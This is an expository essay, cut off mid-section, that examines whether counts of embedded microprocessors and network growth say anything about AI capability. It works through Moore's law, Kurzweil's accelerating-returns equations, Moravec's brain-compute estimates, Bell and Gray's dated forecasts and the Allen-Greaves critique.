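# Growth in Embedded Microprocessors and Networks as Evidence about Artificial Intelligence

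## What is being counted, and what the counts are meant to show

A microprocessor is a single silicon chip that does a computer's processing by executing stored instructions. Manufacturers have made them since about 1970, and most have gone into products not usually called computers, such as cars, washing machines and toys. Data networks now link many of these products to one another and to the internet. Forecasters have long cited the two trends together as a sign that intelligent machines will soon be faster, cheaper and everywhere.

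The forecast claims that computing is spreading, which people can check by counting, and that machines are becoming more capable, meaning that AI systems are getting better results on defined tasks. Either claim could be true without the other. In December 1999 Slater, a columnist for the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, put the number of microprocessors made at more than ten billion, compared with about three-quarters of a billion personal computers sold. Such a figure is good evidence about the spread of computing. Whether it is also evidence about capability depends on what the ten billion chips were and on further steps of argument.

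### One house and one car

Turley (2002), in *Embedded Processors, Part One*, estimated that a middle-class American household had 40 to 50 microprocessors, plus another ten for every PC. The count included one each in the microwave oven, dishwasher, television, television remote control and garage-door opener. Most such chips are microcontrollers (MCUs), which combine a processor, memory and input/output circuits on one cheap chip, so one part can read a dishwasher's sensors and switch its pump and heater. *Small is Beautiful*, an essay on such systems, gives the same household figure and describes processors with no network or central control, each performing one small function.

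"Embedded processor" is a wider term for any processor inside a product that is not sold as a computer, from a four-bit timer chip to a quite powerful processor. The distinction between microcontrollers and microprocessors is loose in practice, and published counts of "microprocessors" usually include both.

Turley counts ten processors per PC, though a buyer in 2002 thought of a PC as having one. The list includes a small processor in the keyboard that repeatedly checks the keys and sends a code when one moves, another in the mouse, one in each disk drive, and more in the graphics and network hardware. A house with two PCs therefore had 60 to 70 processors, of which two, or about 3%, ran the programs the owner chose. That share is close to the one MicroDesign Resources (2000) gave for the whole market, in which computers' central processors made up 2% of microprocessor volume.

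Those two chips belong to general-purpose computers, whose users decide what they compute. Sources disagree about which machines belong in this group. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) includes mobile phones and game consoles, but Turley discusses consoles as embedded systems. The Computer History Museum's *Billions of Hidden Microprocessors*, which puts the share of microprocessors outside computers at 99%, counts smartphones among the devices that are not computers. Hilbert and López's rule is more useful for questions about AI because a phone, unlike a coffee machine, can run programs its maker never thought of. Two published shares may not be comparable if they classify phones differently.

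The usual unit counted in a car is the electronic control unit (ECU), a module with at least one processor that runs one or more of the car's functions. Hitachi's *ECU*, a glossary entry, defines it as a computer plus its peripheral equipment, gives engine, brake and safety control as typical purposes, and notes that a network inside the car connects the units. Turley gives the example of a Volvo in which, when the driver selects reverse, the processor in the automatic transmission signals the processors behind the door mirrors, and the mirrors tilt down so that the driver can see the ground behind the car.

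Suppose the module in one of those mirrors holds two processor chips, a single-core microcontroller for the motor and a three-core custom chip for communication. A core is a complete processor that occupies part of a larger chip. The mirror then counts as one ECU, two chips or four cores. Three cores is a plausible number for a custom chip. Turley cites market research by Gartner/Dataquest in which custom chips with processors inside them already averaged 3.2 processors each, and the average was rising.

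For any one car, then, the number of ECUs can't exceed the number of processor chips, and the number of chips can't exceed the number of cores. A writer who moves from boxes to chips to cores as the years go by will find growth even if the car stays the same. Turley reported 63 microprocessors in a BMW 7-series and 65 in a Mercedes S-class; Hitachi's entry mentions cars with over 100 ECUs. It would be natural to put those figures on one line of a chart, and it would be a mistake, since they count different things. (The direction of change survives in this case: a car with 100 ECUs has at least 100 processors. The rate of growth does not survive.)

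### Four quantities

Even with the definition settled, "growth in processors" can mean growth in any of four quantities. Chip makers and market analysts mostly report units shipped per year, which is a flow. Units in use is a stock, equal to last year's stock plus new shipments minus whatever owners threw away. Computing power per unit is the amount of work one processor can do in a second, which Hilbert and López express in millions of instructions per second. Total computing power is the number of units in use multiplied by their average power. It is a capacity, so a chip that sits idle all day in a garage-door opener adds as much to the total as the same chip running at full speed.

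These four can move in different directions. Imagine a town with 500 simple controllers in use, each with a computing power of 1.

| Year | Units shipped | Units in use | Average power per unit | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 2 | 80 | 550 | 2.3 | 1,270 |
| 3 | 40 | 390 | 4.8 | 1,870 |
| 4 | 400 | 790 | 2.6 | 2,070 |

In year 2 the town buys 80 controllers with a power of 10 each and scraps 30 old ones. Shipments fall by a fifth, while the stock grows and total power more than doubles. In year 3 it installs 40 units with a power of 20 each, which replace 200 old ones. Shipments and the stock both fall, but total power rises by almost half. In year 4 the town buys 400 light bulbs, each containing a processor with a power of 0.5. Shipments rise tenfold and the stock doubles. Total power rises by 11%, but the average power per unit falls.

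Total computing power grew throughout, but an observer with only the shipment figures would report a decline, then a slump, then a boom. Computing power grew least during the boom. The town is invented, but both of its odd years have real counterparts. Engineers do merge several modules into one stronger one, and they put very cheap chips into things that had none.

The columns don't show a fifth quantity, the amount of computing power one user can apply to one problem. The town's 2,070 units of power are spread across 790 separate places, and most of them can run only the program that came with the product.

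### Rates of growth and Moore's law

Writers on computing tend to describe all of these quantities as growing exponentially. The word has an exact meaning. A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage in every period, so that the absolute increase gets larger as the quantity does. With a starting value Q₀ and an annual growth rate g, the value after t years is

Q(t) = Q₀ × (1 + g)^t

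The doubling time T is the value of t at which Q(t) reaches 2Q₀. Setting (1 + g)^T equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Two published growth rates can serve as tests. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) found that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year between 1986 and 2007. They found that application-specific capacity, which comes from processors for one kind of task such as microcontrollers and graphics chips, grew by 83% a year.

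- At 83% a year, T = 0.693 / 0.604 = 1.15 years, or about 14 months.
- At 58% a year, T = 0.693 / 0.457 = 1.52 years, or about 18 months.
- At 3% a year, T = 0.693 / 0.0296 = 23.4 years.

Naik (2014), in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the same doubling times of 14 and 18 months. The 3% case is an arithmetic example, included because a mature market can easily grow at about that rate and because its growth is also exponential. Over ten years the 83% quantity multiplies by about 420, the 58% quantity by 97 and the 3% quantity by 1.34, so readers learn almost nothing from the word "exponential" without a rate.

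Growth rates also multiply, which matters when someone infers one of the four quantities from another. If the number of units in use rises by 3% a year and the average computing power of a unit by 40%, total computing power rises by 1.03 × 1.40 − 1, or 44%. The same stock of machines then takes 23 years to double in number and 23 months to double in total computing power.

The best-known exponential in the subject is the growth in the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component, described by Moore (1965) in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Adding components to a chip at first lowers the cost of each, since they share one piece of silicon and one package. Past some point, a growing share of chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that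 this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divided the trend into its causes. Annual doubling since 1959 amounted to a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 combined. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. Moore thought engineers could gain perhaps another factor of four from such cleverness and no more, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

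Intel's *Press Kit* gives the revised version of Moore's law, which is the one in use, as the observation that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost. (Transistors are the switches that make up most of a chip's components.) By the formula above, this is growth of 41% a year. The law covers only the number of transistors per chip, not how many chips are sold, how fast they run or what the programs on them can do. Speed has not followed the same trend. Horowitz (2014) found that since the mid-1980s the switching speed of a basic circuit had improved 100-fold and the performance of a single processor on ordinary programs more than 3,000-fold, while transistor counts continued to grow exponentially at a steady rate.

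People often confuse these quantities. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, took the 58% growth in world computing capacity to be roughly the rate of Moore's law, "a doubling every 18 months". Moore's two papers give periods of 12 and 24 months, not 18. World capacity also depends on how many machines people buy and keep, which the number of transistors per chip does not measure.

Moore's revision is also a reason for caution about other growth curves. The rate changed because one source of the growth was running out, and he could see that only by asking what the curve consisted of. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the prediction then became self-fulfilling because the industry set its engineers the task of keeping up with it. The growth rate of world computing capacity may have changed similarly. AI Impacts (2016) estimated that capacity grew by between 0 and 25% a year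 after 2007, well below earlier rates, though the wide range reflects poor data.

### From counts to forecasts

With the terms in place, the argument that runs from chips to intelligent machines comes down to four claims:

1. Processors are spreading.
2. Processing is getting cheaper.
3. Therefore intelligent systems will spread.
4. Therefore machine capability will grow fast.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two. In 1965 Moore predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications, all because he expected costs to fall. By 1975 he reported that the cost per function had dropped several thousand-fold. Turley's engine controller is another example of falling cost. It was a processor comparable, when it came out, to those in Apple's Macintosh computers, and it sold for a few dollars.

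People disagree about the two "therefore" steps. Cheap processors can help spread intelligent systems, but they don't create the ability to do something intelligent. Somebody must have a program that does so and fits within the memory and electrical power of a cheap chip. The step to fast-growing capability also requires the premise that more hardware makes machines more capable, and a decision about whether to measure total computing power or the computing power available for one task. Units shipped are a bad proxy for the first, as the invented town showed, and may be no proxy at all for the second.

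Three views of these steps have had serious defenders. The first is that growing hardware and networks bring intelligent machines. On this view both steps hold, and the trend can even be used to predict dates. *Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) estimated that computers could match one estimate of the human brain's processing power and memory by 2047 if current trends continued. The second view is that processor counts are weak evidence about intelligence. Neither step then follows, because a controller with a fixed program does the same narrow job however many copies are made. The third view is that capability comes from concentrated computing power. On this view hardware does drive capability, but only through the many fast chips that a developer can use for a single system, and the processors in dishwashers and door mirrors contribute almost nothing.

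## The view that growing hardware and networks bring intelligent machines

In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) described a future in which computers would be everywhere and people would stop noticing them. Weiser, who worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, compared computers to electric motors. A typical factory around 1900 had one engine, which drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. When motors became small and cheap, each tool got its own, and later a single machine held many. Weiser found 22 motors in the shop manual of a typical car, whose driver uses them without thinking about them.

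Weiser wanted hundreds of computers in every room. He got the figure by counting the things in a room that already carry information, which included more than 100 small ones, such as labels, notes and thermostats, along with 10 or 20 the size of a page and one or two the size of a blackboard. His laboratory was experimenting with computers in all three sizes. One of the smallest was a badge that sent its wearer's identity to receivers around the building. With that information alone, doors could open for the right person, telephone calls could follow people from room to room, and a diary could record who had met whom. Weiser wrote that this needed no "revolution in artificial intelligence."

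Weiser therefore supports the claim that useful automatic behavior will spread along with cheap chips, but he expects very little of any one machine. The alarm clock in his imagined household recognizes only two words, "yes" and "no". He expected adequate hardware by 2000, since processor speeds had reached a million instructions per second in 1986 and were doubling every year. He called software and networks "more problematic" because operating systems couldn't handle devices that came and went, and radio networks had too few channels for hundreds of machines in a room.

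Bell and Gray had fewer doubts about networks. They expected a whole computer, with its memory and network connection, to fit on one chip that cost almost nothing. Manufacturers would put such chips into phones, light switches, motors and the walls of buildings. Networks of them would drive vehicles and exchange data with chips in the road.

Bell and Gray's confidence came from growth rates. In 1997 processor speed, storage capacity and transmission rates were each growing by 60% a year, or about a hundredfold per decade. Prices of complete systems fell more slowly, by about 20% a year, or tenfold per decade. Bell had argued since 1975 that a tenfold fall in price creates a new class of computer with new uses. Million-dollar mainframes led to minicomputers at $100,000, workstations at $20,000 and personal computers at $2,000. If the series continues, computers will eventually become cheap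 enough to put into anything, and Bell and Gray thought there would be 100,000 times as many of them by 2047.

### Computers that act without a person

Tennenhouse (2000), Intel's director of research, asked in *Proactive Computing* what all these processors should do. He used a projection that 8.3 billion processors would ship in 2000, of which only 150 million, about 2%, would go into PCs, servers and similar computers. A slide presenting the same argument, *Beyond Interactive Computing*, describes the other 98% as embedded, equipped with sensors and actuators (parts that move or switch something, such as a valve or a brake), and becoming networked.

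Tennenhouse argued that most new computers interact directly with the physical world and rarely or never with people. The data they collect stay inside the product because it has no network connection. Electronic Design's *Help Wanted* (2000), a report on a talk he gave that March, put the networked share of processors at 2%, and he estimated that connecting the embedded ones would multiply the number of internet nodes by about fifty. But nobody can operate a thousand machines at once, and many of them have to react faster than a person can. He concluded that the machines should sense and act by themselves, while people set policy and supervise. Antilock brakes already worked this way, with a processor that senses what the wheels are doing and adjusts the brakes before the driver could.

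This is a good argument about autonomy, which is easy to confuse with capability. An antilock brake, for example, acts without a person but does only one job. Most of the chips in the projection were modest, since 78% of the processors due to ship in 2000 were microcontrollers that handled data only four or eight bits at a time. Tennenhouse called such parts extremely primitive by the standards of a PC, and complained that engineers were using their ingenuity to squeeze functions into them. He wanted chip makers to supply spare capacity and researchers to write the software that would use it.

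### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Unlike Weiser's and Tennenhouse's arguments, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's required the growth to continue for a long time, and he offered a theory of why it would. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one approached its limits, engineers moved to another. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but saw no reason for the larger trend to end with it.

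He put the theory into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. V, the "velocity" of computation, is the number of calculations per second that a unit of money buys. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computing devices, and t is time. The simplest version has two equations, in which c₁ and c₂ are constants:

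V = c₁ × W

dW/dt = c₂ × V

The equation for V assumes that twice the knowledge buys twice the computing for the same money. Kurzweil considers this cautious, since inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. The equation for dW/dt, the rate at which knowledge grows, assumes that engineers learn faster in direct proportion to the computing a dollar buys. Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) carries his account of the mechanism: people designed the first computers on paper, whereas their successors use workstations that work out many of the details of the next generation. Putting the expression for V into the equation for knowledge gives

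dW/dt = c₁ × c₂ × W

W = W₀ × e^(c₁ × c₂ × t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge grows exponentially, and V grows at the same rate because it is proportional to W. The doubling time is ln 2 / (c₁ × c₂), so yearly doubling needs c₁ × c₂ = 0.693 per year.

V is computing per dollar, and W is know-how about building computers. Only V can be compared with data, because W has no agreed unit. Neither measures intelligence, so both equations would hold even in a world with excellent hardware and no programs worth running on it.

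The exponential result also depends on learning speeding up in strict proportion to V. If chip design gets harder, so that doubling V speeds up learning by only 41% (the square root of two), knowledge grows roughly as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The appendix treats the case where learning speeds up more than proportionally and W reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects that outcome because matter and energy are finite.

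His preferred version makes growth faster than exponential. He adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially too. With dW/dt = c₂ × N × V, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Fitted to the twentieth-century machines, this gives a formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

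Networks enter the mathematics at only one point. Bell and Gray used Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users, n. Kurzweil thinks this overstates the value and prefers n × log n. Doubling a network of a million users multiplies its value by four under Metcalfe's law and by about 2.1 under Kurzweil's formula. He then adds a term of the same form, W × log W, to the growth of knowledge (W), treating pieces of knowledge as nodes that benefit from one another. This again makes growth faster than exponential, but the appendix contains no separate measurement to support the term.

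### What the many curves are for

Kurzweil's books and essays contain many growth curves besides the one for computing per dollar, partly to show that the pattern is not peculiar to chips. The curves also illustrate how exponential growth escapes notice. The internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside the field paid attention. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time. Kurzweil told a similar story about the Human Genome Project in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*. Halfway through the project, researchers had collected 1% of the genome, but the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1% into more than 100%.

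The internet curve tracks the internet's spread, and the genome curve tracks the output of laboratory machines. Neither shows a machine getting better at a task that needs intelligence, so they support the capability claim only if a single process drives all such curves, as Kurzweil believes. He also predicted that computers would disappear by 2009, much as Weiser had imagined, with eyeglasses and contact lenses writing images directly onto the retina, but ordinary people were still looking at screens that year.

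Kurzweil gives stronger evidence in his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He notes that smartphones and social media went from almost nothing to connecting most of the world's population. He also lists what AI systems had learned to do since 2005, such as playing Go, writing essays and passing bar exams, and credits new algorithms and large amounts of data, supported by cheap computing. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. He concludes that the world is on schedule to reach the "Singularity" around 2045. This is his term for a merger with AI that multiplies the power of human minds millions of times.

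His own formula gives an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, roughly 20 times the reported 11,200. The reported gain works out to 68% a year, or a doubling every 16 months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. Growth continued, but without the acceleration that gives the law its name. The shortfall makes little difference to his dates, because at a doubling every 16 months, a factor of 20 takes less than six years to make up.

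### From processing speed to brains

To get from calculations per second to intelligence, forecasters needed some estimate of what a brain does. The best known comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programs for robot vision do a similar job:

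- The retina reports on edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A program needs about 100 instructions for each such report, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina. The result is 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admits is probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of thousands of neurons do together. The result also depends on the choice of scale. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons rather than by volume and arrived at 10¹³.

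Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the estimated power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would fit the estimate. But a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check rules out very little.

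Other writers used other figures.

| Source | Brain's operations per second | Basis | When hardware matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by size | 2020s, in cheap machines |
| Bell and Gray | 10¹⁵ | An estimate by Peter Cochrane | By 2047 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10¹⁶ | Reproducing what each brain region does | 2023, for $1,000 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10¹⁹ | Simulating neurons and their connections in detail | About 2031, by the formula above |

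The highest estimate is 100,000 times the lowest, but this gap doesn't defeat the view if computing power grows fast enough. Under Kurzweil's formula, going from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ takes less than nine extra years, which is why people who hold the view can be relaxed about not knowing which estimate is right.

This view depends on the growth rate. Bell and Gray expected a computer of 2010 to execute 15 billion instructions per second. If speed then grows by 60% a year, and one instruction counts as one operation, computers reach 10¹⁵ operations per second in about 2034. But the only gain Bell and Gray called safe to predict by 2047 was 100,000-fold, which requires only 16% growth a year after 2010. At that rate, the 2047 computer would still be about 300 times too slow.

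Hardware that matches the brain's speed also needs the right software. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, concedes that without the right methods the result is only an extremely fast calculator. He answers that brain scanning is also improving exponentially, so within 30 years scientists would have a complete map of the brain and a mathematical model of each region. Moravec also allowed time for software. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected the hardware in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines of that speed to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. Bell and Gray expected brain-scale hardware within 50 years, but thought a computer was unlikely to pass for a person in a face-to-face video conversation in that time.

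The best evidence that better hardware produces capability came from cases where the methods had barely changed. Schmidhuber (2006), in *2006*, a survey of AI's history, observed that Deep Blue ran a fairly standard algorithm on a very fast computer. Speech recognition, machine translation and computer vision, he wrote, were becoming feasible on PCs mainly because PCs had become 1,000 times more powerful in about a decade. Schmidhuber thought supercomputers had about 1% of a brain's raw power and would become a million times more powerful by 2031, giving them the raw power of 10,000 brains. He called that a trivial prediction, but it depends on the growth rate. At Bell and Gray's hundredfold per decade, the figure for 2031 is 1,000 brains.

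Moravec proposed a way to give cheap machines such abilities. Large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the learning. The manufacturer would then copy the finished program into any number of robots with modest processors. If that works, a cheap chip needs only enough power to run the program, and the spread of processors increases the number of machines that can run intelligent software. This is probably the most defensible link between the two trends, but the learning, which is the hard part, would still happen on the factory's computers.

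### How Bell and Gray's dated forecasts turned out

Bell and Gray gave dates, so later readers can check whether the forecasts came true. Several of the forecasts came from others. Bell and Gray described the dates for speech and translation as widely shared expectations, and they took the 2010 hardware figures from a 1994 semiconductor industry roadmap.

The prediction of a useful speech typewriter by 2000 more or less came true. Kurzweil dictated his January 2001 essay to a personal computer, which transcribed it. But he was not a typical user, since he had built speech recognition products himself, and "useful" is a low standard.

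Bell and Gray forecast automatic translation of speech by 2010. Schmidhuber's remarks show that speech recognition and statistical translation were both becoming practical on PCs by 2006, and a system that combined them was feasible by 2010. Whether the forecast succeeded depends on how good the translation had to be, which Bell and Gray didn't specify.

The forecast for 2010 was memory chips of 8 gigabytes and computers with 30 gigabytes. The chip forecast failed, as the largest memory chips in production that year held about half a gigabyte, a sixteenth of the predicted size. Buyers could get a server with 30 gigabytes, but only by paying for many more chips than the forecast implied.

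The figure of 15 billion instructions per second for processing speeds by 2010 looks about right. In an excerpt on a Foresight Institute page, Moravec rates the personal computers of 2008 as a match for a brain weighing a tenth of a gram, which is about 7 billion instructions per second on his scale. Growth of 60% a year would bring that to 17 billion by 2010.

Two other predictions were less accurate. Bell and Gray hoped that by 2010 every product with electronics, including toys and household appliances, would understand speech and talk back, but most did neither. They also thought scientific computing would stay on specialized machines descended from Cray supercomputers, because networks of ordinary computers communicate too slowly. But within about a year, Moravec described the most powerful experimental supercomputers as assemblies of thousands or tens of thousands of microprocessors.

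Bell and Gray had warned that Bell's software forecasts tended to be optimistic and his hardware forecasts conservative. In 1960 he predicted that speech research would take 20 years to make useful progress, but it took nearly twice as long. In 1975 he correctly predicted that a million-dollar computer system would cost $8,000 by 1997, but he did not foresee sales of 100 million personal computers a year. The 2010 results fit this pattern only in part. Speech in every appliance was late, as the pattern would suggest, but dictation arrived about on time, and memory chips, which are pure hardware, fell far short of the forecast.

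## The view that processor counts say little about intelligence

Critics of the whole approach argue that even if processors and networks kept growing exactly as forecast, their growth would give no reason to expect intelligent machines by any particular year. This objection is more basic than a complaint about Bell and Gray's errors, most of which were in timing and which a defender could fix by moving a few dates.

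### Brakes and drivers

An antilock brake controller helps a car stop safely, but no number of them could drive one. A driver has to recognize a pedestrian, guess whether she will step off the curb and decide what to do, and no brake controller contains any part of a program for that. Connecting a thousand controllers could help a town find its icy roads, but it wouldn't supply the missing program.

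In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher of science Nordmann (2008) makes the same argument about medicine. A "lab on a chip" can take more and more measurements from one drop of blood, and enthusiasts expected a second Moore's law to transform diagnosis. Nordmann argues that doctors already have more measurements than they can use. Interpreting them takes advances in systems biology and pathology, and better chips don't make those fields advance faster. He objects that believers in the Singularity extrapolate Moore's law twice, first into the future and then to other fields, including the cognitive sciences.

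Even a measure of performance can mislead if the goal is far enough away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) gives an example from quantum computing, where researchers hope to break RSA, a common form of encryption, by finding the prime factors of very large numbers. He reports that a group at IBM factored the number 15, which has four bits, in 2001, and that by late 2024 the record was a 35-bit number. The largest number factored had therefore doubled 31 times in 23 years. That growth is exponential, but each doubling adds only one bit, and the smallest numbers that RSA uses in practice have 1,024 bits. At 31 bits every 23 years, the remaining 989 bits would take more than 700 years, though Brooks says 500.

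A reader who commented on Nordmann's article replied, fairly, that accelerating technology is only supporting evidence, and that the real question is whether people can gather enough processing power to "(somehow) generate a self-improving AI." The word "somehow" leaves out how the program would be written. The reply is also an argument for the importance of hardware rather than of processor counts, since processing power spread over a thousand brakes doesn't help with one hard program. The counts still have some value as a measure of readiness, because once somebody has written a program that can drive, the number of cars with suitable processors and sensors limits how fast it can spread.

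### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves thought that writing the program was the main difficulty. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, argued that running today's software faster would not be enough to reach the Singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
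2. That software has to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely to succeed by 2045.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which is based on what Allen and Greaves call the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance takes more work than the one before. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem. In their example, which appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

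The essayist Gwern quotes the writer Ramez Naam's numerical version of the idea. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that a designer of intelligence N can do N units in the time allowed. An AI twice as intelligent as its human team can do two units. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI. The result depends on the deadline, though. Given twice as long, the AI can do four units of work and design a mind as intelligent as itself, and with more time it can design a more intelligent one.

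Kurzweil replied within about a week. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and cited only the 2001 essay. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both sides, and two of Kurzweil's arguments there deserve attention.

Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil replied by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics. The path of a single gas particle is unpredictable, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thinks research projects are like the particles. The comparison is weak, since physicists can derive the behavior of a gas from that of its particles and nobody has done anything similar for research. It also misses the objection, because Allen and Greaves were asking about software and the regularities Kurzweil cites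 are in price-performance and capacity.

Kurzweil's argument about the genome is better. He took Allen to hold that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, in which case a full design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the brain's design has to fit in the genome, and Kurzweil estimates that it takes up only tens of millions of bytes. A design that short can't list 100 trillion connections one by one, so it must repeat a much smaller number of patterns. This limits the length of the design, but it doesn't show that the resulting brain is easy to understand, because short rules can have very complicated consequences, as they do in chess.

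Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued with brain scanning in mind that understanding was unnecessary, because people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Later AI systems support the same conclusion without relying on brain scanning. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots, choose a network design and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts text well. The developers have no theory of cognition to start from and can explain only part of what the finished program does.

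So Allen and Greaves were wrong to say that software of this kind had to wait for a deep understanding of cognition. They listed building it from scratch as a possible route, but thought AI research was far from managing it. AI Impacts had pointed out that nobody could judge such claims without comparable measures of progress in AI and brain science, which Allen and Greaves's essay didn't provide. The success of LLMs doesn't show that Kurzweil's favored route was right either, since the map of the brain he was counting on played almost no part in it.

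### Exponentials that end

The objection about software would hold even if hardware grew forever. But hardware won't, and growth that begins exponentially and then levels off often follows a logistic curve, also called an S-curve:

N = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling it approaches, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the time at which N reaches half the ceiling. Differentiating gives

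dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

and dividing by N gives the proportional growth rate, r × (1 − N/K). At 1% of its ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of its initial rate. At 10% it grows at 90% of that rate, and at half the ceiling it grows at 50%.

A forecaster can learn little from early data. For example, two quantities can both start at 1 and at first double every year, even if one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 100,000.

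| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 13 | 891 | 7,572 |
| 20 | 999 | 91,294 |

By year 7 the first quantity has passed a tenth of its ceiling, but it is only 11% below the other one, and historical estimates of computing power often have larger errors than that. Three years later it is at half its ceiling and can at most double again. The climb from 10% to 50% of a ceiling takes ln 9 / r, or 3.2 of the original doubling times, so forecasters have little warning that growth is ending.

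In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected dates for milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology from 13 sources and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to them. He preferred the logistic curve, which implied that change was then at its fastest and would slow down. Kurzweil plotted Modis's milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* and took them as evidence of acceleration. Both readings depend on which events people choose to call milestones, and historians tend to remember more of the recent ones.

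Kurzweil accepts that particular technologies level off. He answered Allen as he had in 2001, arguing that engineers move to a new technology when the old one nears its limits. This is a reasonable account of what happened, but as a forecast it assumes from a few successes in one industry that the next replacement will arrive in time.

The accelerating version of Kurzweil's law is harder to defend, because taken literally it implies that the rate of progress will become infinite. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, considers the claim that the rate will double in 14 years and then again in seven. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the intervals (14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on) add up to 28 years, when the rate would reach infinity. Kurzweil agrees that this is physically impossible, so he and his critics disagree about how far away the limit is, which the curve can't settle.

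### When processors stopped getting faster

Clock speed, the pace at which a processor works through its steps, is the clearest real case of steady growth that slowed sharply. Intel's Pentium ran at 100 million cycles a second (100 MHz) in 1994, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in late 2004, an increase of 44% a year. Another ten years at that rate would have given about 144 GHz. Instead, Intel dropped its plan for a 4 GHz Pentium 4, and in 2024 its fastest desktop chip ran at 6.2 GHz in short bursts. A forecaster in 2003 would have seen more than thirty years of rising clock speeds and no sign of a slowdown.

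The cause was heat. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance of its circuits, V the voltage and f the clock speed. For decades each generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, which allowed a faster clock. By about 2005 engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because the transistors leaked too much current when off.

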